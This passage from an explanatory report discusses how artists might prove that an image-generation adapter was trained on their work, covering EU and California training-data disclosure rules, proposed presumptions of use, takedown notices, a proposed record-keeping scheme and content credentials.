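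An automated judge is also hard to check against the courts when judges themselves distrust the legal test. In *Sedlik*, two of the judges who upheld the verdict called the Ninth Circuit's test "flawed" and "standardless". Experts can help with the first part of that test, which compares specific elements, but jurors decide the second part "with no expert assistance". The artist must succeed on both.

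An audit can therefore help defeat a claim in California but cannot win one by itself. Skidmore lost on the first part of the test, so the jury never reached the second. An auditor's list of shared details could end a weak claim in the same way. Even if the list is long and specific, the artist still has to persuade jurors who compare the two pictures for themselves.

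## What disclosure rules require and what a useful record contains

An artist would rarely need a statistical test if everyone who trained an adapter had to say which pictures they used. The European Union and California now require some AI developers to describe their training data. Legislators wrote both laws mainly for large models, and only California's is likely to apply to someone who trains an adapter on one artist's works.

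### The European Union's training summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The summary is meant partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025), which describes it as a "common minimal baseline".

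The template asks about types and sources of data rather than individual works. Pinsent Masons explains that providers who collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most. The template requires the top 10% of domains by volume, with a shorter list for small companies. An illustrator's own website may be too small to appear. If the list includes a large picture-sharing site where she has posted work, she learns that the provider copied from that site, but not whether it copied her work.

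The duty also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Giving an adapter away does not automatically put it outside these rules. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) treats uploading a model to a public repository as a way of placing it on the market, and free supply counts if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. What exempts the maker of an adapter is the small amount of computing involved. Under the same guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if

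C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the amount of computing used for training.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 processors. The threshold is a third of that, or 50,000 hours. Ogbogu Kalu fine-tuned the Hollie Mengert model in about two and a half hours. If his processor was as fast as an A100, he used about 1/20,000 of the threshold. A LoRA adapter usually needs no more computing than that, because its training updates far fewer weights.

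Freshfields explains that a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²³ operations instead, or about 3.3 × 10²². An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it could do no more than 2.8 × 10¹⁸ in two and a half hours. Kalu would have had to train for about 12,000 times as long to reach the limit.

Even the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, may not be covered by these rules, because its training may have used fewer than 10²³ operations, the Commission's rough indicator of a general-purpose model. Its 150,000 A100 hours of training would come to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations at full speed, but real training often runs at less than half of full speed. The Commission can still treat a model below the indicator as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

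The threshold sensibly spares small developers from documenting a model they did not build, but it works badly for artists. The developer of a base model must publish a summary of training data in which any one illustrator's work is a negligible part, while someone who fine-tunes a model entirely on her pictures does not have to disclose anything. The Commission already limits the duties of modifiers who cross the threshold to the changes they made and the new data they used. If the same duties applied to adapters, the required document would be very short, and the artist would need no other.

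The guidelines do not bind courts. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the compute threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, while fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. If Stability AI trained an adapter on an artist's pictures, it could not rely on the one-third rule to leave the pictures out of its summary, though the summary might still describe them only as part of a larger dataset.

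### California's law on training data

California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold. It defines a developer as anyone, including an individual, who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system or service for the public to use. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024), interprets this as covering someone who fine-tunes a third party's model.

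An adapter that makes Stable Diffusion draw like a particular illustrator seems to meet the definition, since producing her style is a new function. Its maker could reply that an adapter is a file of weights, which does nothing until users load it into a system they put together themselves. This argument is much weaker for someone offering the adapter as an online service. No court has yet decided this.

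A developer must post the documentation on their own website before making the system available to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The law lists twelve topics. For an adapter, the most useful are

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, which may be a range;
- whether the datasets include copyrighted material;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
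- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

These answers would reveal much more about an adapter than about a base model. "Public internet data" is a useless answer to an illustrator who wants to know about one drawing, whereas an adapter's record could say "forty illustrations from her portfolio site, collected in March 2026, unlicensed", which would practically settle copying in fact. The law does not require a list of works in either case, but a small dataset leaves much less room for a vague answer.

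The wording still leaves gaps. A trainer may name either the sources or the owners of the data, so he could name Mengert's website without mentioning that Disney owns some of the pictures on it. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that an earlier version required a description of each dataset, but legislators changed this to a "high-level summary" because detailed disclosures might let competitors work out what data a developer used. Some developers may claim that one summary of all their datasets is enough, though the firm thinks this arguably goes against the law's purpose.

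*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the large companies have published little. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users. AB 2013, California's disclosure law, also sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets private people sue only if they lost money or property because of the violation. A hobbyist who ignores AB 2013 therefore runs little risk.

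xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, is trying to have the law blocked. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, so the duty remains in force for now. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a free-speech organisation supports the state, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

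### Proposals to presume that a work was used

Some legislators would rather shift the burden of proof to developers. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that generative models on the EU market had used protected works. Under such a rule, a developer who denies using a work would have to prove that it did not use it. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). It does not bind the Commission. *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (Brussels Signal, 2026) reports industry warnings that the resolution's demands would impose crippling burdens on European companies.

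France has come closer to enacting a presumption of use. In April 2026, the Senate voted unanimously for a bill by Senator Laure Darcos. Its single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), would require a civil court to presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made that plausible. Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026) reports that a National Assembly committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day, the Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill, so it is not law.

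The French presumption could be very powerful in a dispute over style. An output in an illustrator's manner might well count as an indication that the trainer used her pictures, and he would then have to prove that he had not. But a style match is weak evidence when he may have used a close imitator's work instead. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article in Journal du Net, objects that it is impossible to prove such a negative. The objection is strong for a model trained on billions of pictures, but much weaker for an adapter trained on 40, because its maker could keep all of them and show them to the court.

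Even in France, the artist would gain only a presumption of use. She would still have to show that an output took her protected expression. Ludmann's *Amendement N°AC5* (2026) would have gone further by giving an identifiable author a claim when generated content was close enough to her style to risk confusing the public. That would have created something like a right in a body of work, which courts in most countries have refused to recognise. The committee left the proposal out of the text it adopted in June (Assemblée nationale, *Texte de la commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation*, 2026).

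The committee also rejected an amendment that would have lifted the presumption for any provider that met the transparency duties in Article 53. Bothorel (2026), in *Amendement N° AC9*, argued that the amendment would keep French law consistent with the AI Act. But an Article 53 summary does not list works, so a provider could have escaped the presumption without disclosing whether it had used a particular work.

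American proposals focus on records. A California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted materials they train on. The April 2025 version (California Legislature, 2025) covers people who substantially modify a model and make it available to Californians, so it could apply to adapters. In the U.S. Senate, the TRAIN Act, reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that the developer used their work. If the developer refused to comply, the court would presume copying.

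In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make developers disclose the works they use. The House of Commons rejected the requirement each time, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers only to report on the subject.

### What hosting sites ask of uploaders

The sites that host adapters could ask for the missing information in the forms every uploader has to fill in. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to write a model card, a page describing the model, with fields for the base model, datasets and licence. Civitai asks for the base model and any trigger words, and lets uploaders attach their training pictures. Neither site generally requires uploaders to list every training work.

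Artists can send both sites a notice under Section 512 of the US Copyright Act. The notice must identify a copyrighted work and the material that infringes it, and must come from the owner or the owner's agent. A site that removes the file promptly can avoid paying damages for its user's infringement. The uploader may then send a counter-notice, and the site restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

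This notice procedure works better against a copied picture than against an adapter. An artist who complains only that a file imitates her style has not identified a work. If she lists the pictures in the training set, the uploader can reply that the file doesn't contain them, a point on which the London and Munich courts differed. Her best notice would attach the original picture, a near copy that the adapter produced, and the prompt used. Mengert would need Disney's authorisation to send a notice about the pictures that Disney owns.

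A site could require a list of training works before publishing any adapter that uses a living artist's name as its trigger word, and it could do this without judging infringement. Uploaders could avoid the requirement by inventing a different word, but that would make their adapters harder for the artist's fans to find.

### A record that serves both legal questions

A useful record for an adapter trained on 40 pictures has an entry for each picture, a description of the training run, and tests of the finished file. The table shows what each part can prove.

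| Part of the record | What it helps to prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and saved copy of each training file | Which files the trainer says he used | That he used no others |
| Source, date, copyright owner and licence | Access, permission and who may sue | That the licence is genuine |
| Captions and number of repetitions | What the trainer linked to each word | What the adapter learned |
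| Base model's name, version and hash | Where the training started | What the base model had already seen |
| Software, settings and random seed | That somebody else can repeat the run | Anything about expression |
| Near-copy tests, with all outputs | How often outputs came close to a particular work | Whether the shared parts are original |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. If two files have the same hash under a standard such as SHA-256, they are almost certainly identical. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't rule out that two files show the same picture. An illustrator who compares the record with her own files may find no matches because her website resized every picture. The trainer should therefore keep the files themselves, or add a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when somebody resizes or compresses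 a picture.

The software settings let an auditor check whether the record is complete. Suppose a trainer lists 40 pictures by a licensed imitator but actually used the illustrator's own. An auditor can repeat the run with the listed pictures, captions, base model and random seed. If the record is true, the new weights should be very close to the published ones. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so she should repeat the run several times to see how much variation to expect. This test should distinguish an imitator's pictures from the artist's, which style audits cannot do reliably. It takes hours, while repeating the training of a base model would take months.

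Captions can also be evidence of the trainer's purpose, which matters under the Japanese guidance. If the trainer wrote "Pim" in the captions for all 15 pictures of the illustrator's fox postman, users can generate Pim by name, and the trainer will have difficulty claiming that he wanted only her palette and line. Captions that describe the fox, the patched coat and the whistle in ordinary words are consistent with an attempt to keep Pim out of the learned style, although they do not prove that the attempt worked.

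The record should say who created any recurring character and when. If Pim comes from an old children's book, the trainer can name the book. This field and the near-copy tests bear most directly on expression, since the rest of the record mainly concerns copying in fact.

For the near-copy tests, the trainer should use ordinary prompts as well as the full training captions, because Wu, Zhang and Wu recovered far more pictures with full captions than with short ones. He should record the adapter strength and random seed for every image, repeat the prompts with the adapter switched off, and keep the closest training picture for each output. If he finds no near copies among n images, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is

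p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

at 95% confidence. With 25 images for each of the 40 captions, n is 1,000 and p is about 0.3%. The result applies only to the prompts and settings tested, and the formula assumes that the images are independent. A site where users generated a million images under the same conditions could still have up to 3,000 near copies.

A dishonest trainer could write all this after a complaint arrives. Trainers can rule this out by lodging a hash of the whole record with the hosting site when they publish the adapter. If they later change even one caption, the record will no longer match the hash. A matching hash proves that the record existed on that date, but somebody still has to check that the record is true.

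### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

At five minutes a picture, finding the owner and licence of 40 pictures would take more than three hours, which is longer than Kalu's training run. Software can fill in most of the rest of the record. Some popular training programs already write the settings and a count of the caption words into the adapter file, though users can delete them. Keeping a record is a reasonable amount of work for somebody who sells an adapter but a lot for a teenager who trains one for fun, so a rule might exempt adapters that people keep to themselves.

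Privacy is a better reason not to publish everything. An illustrator who trains an adapter on her own work may include unpublished sketches or private commissions, and captions can name real people. Publishing only the hashes does not fully protect privacy, because anyone who already has a copy of a picture can calculate its hash and check whether it was in the set.

xAI argues that competitors could learn which data to gather from even an incomplete description of its sources, as Popular AI reports, and in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) the company says the Californian law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. That is plausible for a company that spends heavily on finding unusual data. It is hard to take seriously for an adapter that advertises an artist's name, since everyone can guess where the pictures came from. A trainer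 may have better grounds for keeping his captions and settings secret, because they can take real skill to get right.

All three objections are much weaker if only a summary is public. The trainer could publish the number of pictures, their sources and owners, and a hash of the full record, then show the rest to a court or an independent auditor if somebody sues.

A harder problem is that an honest record can be used against the trainer who keeps it. If he writes down that he took 40 pictures from a leaked folder, he gives the artist most of her case, but if he deletes everything, she has to rely on statistics. A duty to keep records will therefore do little unless trainers are penalized for losing them. A presumption that the trainer used the artist's works would be such a penalty, but he should be able to rebut it with a record that an auditor can reproduce. Otherwise a trainer who had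 licensed an imitator's work instead would gain nothing by documenting it.

### Why content credentials do not fill the gap

Companies often promote content credentials, which are signed records attached to files, as a way to show where pictures come from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the main standard. A credential can record who made a picture, when and with what software, and it includes a hash of the picture that lets a program detect later changes. The signature identifies the signer but does not guarantee that they told the truth.

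A credential attached to a generated picture of a harbour can record that an AI model made it, and perhaps which one. It normally contains no information about the pictures used to train the model. The generator could not identify those from the harbour picture, because it makes every image from the same weights.

Credentials on the artist's own pictures do not pass into the adapter either. They are usually stored in a part of the file that training programs ignore, since the encoder receives only the pixels. A mark hidden in the pixels may reappear in the outputs, unlike a signed statement stored beside them.

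Artists still have reasons to use credentials. A dated credential could help the illustrator show that she had drawn Pim before somebody else did, and she can attach a statement that she does not permit training. If the trainer saved her original files, the credentials may still be in his copies and would support her account of where he got them. But many websites strip credentials from uploaded pictures, and screenshots do not include them, so their absence proves nothing. A trainer can also sign a credential for the adapter itself and list the training pictures in it. This would be convenient for publishing the record, but an auditor would still have to repeat the training run to check whether the list was complete.
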